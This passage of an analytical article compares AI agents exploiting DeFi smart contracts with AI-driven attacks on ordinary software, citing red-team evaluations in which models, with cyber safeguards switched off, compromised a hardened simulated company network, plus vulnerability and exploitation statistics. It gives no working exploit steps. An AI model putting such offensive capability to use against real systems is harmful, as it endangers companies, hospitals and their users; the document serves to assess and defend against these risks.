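| Ability to reverse the damage | Rare | Common for payments and lost files, impossible for leaked secrets | A special case |
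| Defenders who can respond | Anyone can watch, with seconds or minutes to act | Mostly the owner, with hours or days to act | A special case |

### Reading the code

Open-source software is as easy to inspect as a contract with verified source code. Xiao and colleagues expect open-source code, including obscure libraries and old, forgotten interfaces, to be among the first to face the same automated searching. They think proprietary programs will follow as agents get better at working from machine code.

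Some evidence for this already exists. The security firm VulnCheck tracks flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, including flaws in commercial products such as Microsoft Windows and open-source ones such as Linux. Software that runs only on a company's own servers is better hidden, because outsiders see its responses but not its code.

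Contracts are also small. Ethereum long limited each one to about 24 kilobytes of machine code, whereas the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has tens of millions of lines. An agent that can read a whole contract for $1.22 can't read a whole operating system for that price. But size seems to give less protection than it used to. According to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026), the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026.

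### Knowing that an attack will work, and getting paid for it

A thief can test an exploit on a private copy of a blockchain until it works, then use it once. Someone breaking into a company may have a copy of the same software, but not of the company's settings, passwords and alarms. Each failed attempt on the real network could alert the company.

Tests on ordinary systems are therefore better evidence of whether agents can cope without such clean feedback. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the OpenAI model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". That is rapid progress, but an attacker using GPT-6 Astra still couldn't count on success against a particular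 target.

Getting paid is also usually harder. An intruder who copies a company's files has to find a buyer or persuade the company to pay for silence. The exceptions are systems that send money. The Hacker News reports that in the Indian attacks CERT-In warned about, attackers tampered with business records and approvals so that legitimate payment systems paid out. CERT-In didn't disclose the total, but another Indian agency described unauthorized transactions worth tens of millions of rupees.

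Attackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, which is a centralized exchange, not a DeFi protocol. So whether attackers can steal money directly depends on what a system controls, not on whether it runs on a blockchain. In this respect, banks, payroll services and exchanges are closer to DeFi than most software is.

### A hardened company network for $168

The strongest recent evidence from outside DeFi comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

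| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All of the runs were on one network, so they show that the models could break into it reliably, but not how many others they could break into.

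Even so, the institute had expected the network to last much longer. At $168 per success, model fees would hardly matter to someone hoping to extort even $10,000 from a company. The test left out the parts that would be harder, such as avoiding a security team and turning access into money.

According to the institute, the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI says a model can meet that threshold in two ways. It can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is much better evidence for the second, because a test on a single simulated network can't show what would happen on many real ones.

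### Do contract exploits set a lower bound on harm?

Xiao and colleagues argue that their results from smart contracts give a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that AI hacking could cause. Their argument has three steps:

1. Exploiting a contract and exploiting ordinary software take similar skills, such as following how a program runs, checking its limits and writing code.
2. In contracts, researchers can measure the value of those skills directly. The agents took up to $4.6 million in simulation from contracts robbed after the models' training.
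3. The economic impact of the agents' wider hacking abilities must therefore be at least that large.

The conclusion is almost certainly true, but the first step does little to support it. Thefts from contracts are part of the total harm from hacking, so the total must be at least as large, whether or not the skills overlap. The overlap matters only if we want to infer something about harm outside DeFi, and we can't do that from the dollar figure. Xiao and colleagues themselves found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held, so an agent could use the same skill to take $3 million from one contract and $30 from another.

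The additional harm could also be less than $4.6 million, because people had already robbed all 19 of the contracts behind that figure. An agent that carried out the same thefts would have added to the losses only if it took more than they did. The $3,694 from the two flaws that nobody had yet exploited is a better measure of new harm, but it is simulated revenue and doesn't subtract the thefts that defenders could prevent with the same agents.

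The real harm could be far larger. A DeFi thief's gain is often a large share of the victims' loss, but an attack on a hospital could stop the hospital from treating patients even if it earned the attacker nothing. Ordinary break-ins also accounted for most of the money stolen from crypto in 2026. A floor of a few million dollars, or a few thousand, is therefore correct but not very useful when the harm could run into billions.

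#### How much do the skills overlap?

The first step of the argument is still worth testing because it affects whether progress on contracts predicts progress elsewhere. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts in Anthropic's May 2026 test and the first to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and more weakly defended network built by the AI Security Institute.

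Contracts seem much easier than the network partly because the two tests scored success differently. The contract test allowed eight attempts at each contract and counted one success as enough. On the network test, Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute. A model that succeeds three times in ten has about a 94% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so Mythos Preview would probably have passed the network test under the contract test's rule.

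AI agents have improved at exploiting contracts and at breaking into networks over the same period. They went from exploiting 2% of the contracts in recent thefts to more than half in about a year. On networks, they went from sometimes completing an attack on a weakly defended one to reliably breaking into a hardened one in about seven months. This fits the idea that the two abilities rely on shared skills, though models have improved at many things at once. It doesn't establish that agents can exploit contracts any particular length of time before they can break into networks. Tests on contracts are best used to track how quickly the shared skills improve, rather than to estimate their monetary value.

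### Twice as many flaws, but how many more attacks?

Researchers are reporting more flaws in ordinary software, as we would expect if AI makes flaws easier to find. Publicly reported flaws normally receive an identifier in a catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker had 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI.

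In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck divided the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number newly published. That ratio has stayed near 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Some of the exploited flaws were years old, so 1.4% isn't the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used.

A steady share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. There were 495 in the first half of 2026, and the November share, 1.4% of 100,222, is about 1,400. If VulnCheck calculated both shares in the same way, attackers started using about 900 flaws in the four and a half months after June, more than twice as many per month as in the first half of the year.

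Other counts suggest slower growth:

- Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
- Google counted 141 flaws that were new and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports these figures, which imply a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

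Exploitation of software flaws is rising, but probably more slowly than their discovery. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and Hinton reports that attackers had already exploited only one of them. Others may turn out to have been exploited too, because evidence of an attack often appears months later.

DeFi's history is a reason not to rely on the low share of software flaws that get exploited. Attackers left most flawed contracts alone largely because the contracts held too little money to be worth an expert's time. Some flaws in ordinary software are probably unexploited for the same reason, and cheaper attacks would put those at risk. Others would be useless to an attacker even if attacks were free. Nobody seems to know how many unexploited flaws are in each group.

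AI-found flaws don't seem unusually dangerous so far. Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 in VulnCheck's sample, or 1.3%, which is almost the same rate as for flaws in general. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in reports to level off once AI has worked through old code. Cheap scanning could use up the backlog of flawed contracts in much the same way.

### Why 80 days is not an attack window

VulnCheck also measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws in ordinary software. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. The share of exploited flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

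VulnCheck counts these 80 days from when someone publishes a flaw, often with a patch, while the attack windows in DeFi start when a flaw becomes exploitable. The two shouldn't be compared, because a flaw may have existed for years before it was published. Suppose a programmer introduced an exploitable flaw in January 2016, researchers published it on January 1, 2026, and the first evidence of an attack appeared on March 22. VulnCheck would record 80 days, but the attack window would be more than ten years.

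Applying VulnCheck's method to DeFi flaws changes the figures just as much. Truebit's flaw survived for more than four and a half years, but by that method it would have lasted zero days or less, because nobody is known to have published it before the theft. The result would also be zero days or less for Nomad's flaw, which had an attack window of 41 days.

The end points also differ, because a blockchain records the time of a theft to within seconds, while an attack on a company may go unnoticed for months. The true time to first exploitation may therefore be shorter than 80 days.

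A closer equivalent in DeFi is the copycat gap, because it also starts once other people can learn about the flaw. At Nomad, that gap lasted hours at most. Copying an attack on ordinary software usually takes longer because the attacker has to find someone who still runs the vulnerable version, reach their system and find a way to profit.

The fall from 120 to 80 days may also reflect the growing number of published flaws rather than faster attackers. When twice as many flaws come out, a larger share of all known flaws are recent, so the exploited ones will tend to be younger even if attackers work at the same speed. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in its figures for 2024 and 2025. Google's researchers, however, think attackers are speeding up. They attribute the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of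 flaws that already have patches, and suggest that AI may be helping attackers work out a flaw from its patch.

### Repairs, refunds and people on duty

Developers can usually fix ordinary software, unlike a contract that nobody can change. But releasing a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and it can show attackers where to look. When a DeFi team replaces a faulty contract behind a proxy, all users get the fix at once. Liquid Network was more like ordinary software. Its engineers had published at least a partial fix before the theft, but the network was still running an older release.

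Flaws may also be turning up faster than they are being fixed. Anthropic has reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, a program in which its models search for flaws. In VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, Garrity could trace only 126 of them, or about 0.5%, to published flaws. More than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without any update to its public ledger.

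Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published flaws by November 9. This is still less than 2% of that total. These figures don't show how many flaws developers have fixed, because developers can release a fix without publishing the flaw, and some of the findings may not be real flaws. Software that nobody maintains, including many old contracts, may never be fixed.

Damage is often easier to undo outside DeFi. A bank can delay or reverse a suspicious payment, and a company can restore deleted files from a backup. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because he considers a human process a security feature. The record of DeFi thefts largely supports him, since few people can stop a payment that a contract has approved. But human approval isn't always enough. The attackers in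 India got their payments through by abusing established approval procedures. Some damage outside DeFi is also permanent, such as the loss of privacy when medical records are stolen.

Defenders of ordinary networks also have more time. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, while a contract can lose all its funds in one transaction. A security team could use those hours to disconnect machines or cancel passwords if it noticed the intrusion. But this advantage is shrinking. The Hacker News reports that in the Indian attacks, AI tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours.

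Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) covers a November 24, 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also warned that a forgotten key or an exposed interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

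DeFi looks most like an early warning for companies with forgotten keys. Old contracts such as Truebit's also went years without a theft, but flaws are less likely to go unexploited for that long as searching for them gets cheaper. The main difference is that a company can usually still cancel a forgotten key, while the owner of an unchangeable contract may have no way to remove the flaw.

The NCSC also found that the attackers' current tools are noisy and easy to detect. But an NCSC official quoted in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) says companies may struggle to respond as quickly as the tools work, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An automatic pause at a small protocol inconveniences its customers for a few hours, but a program that wrongly disconnected a hospital's computers could put patients in danger. Many companies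 will therefore want a person to approve such decisions, which takes time. The NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter. If they are, a security team could lose much of its warning time before that person hears about the attack.
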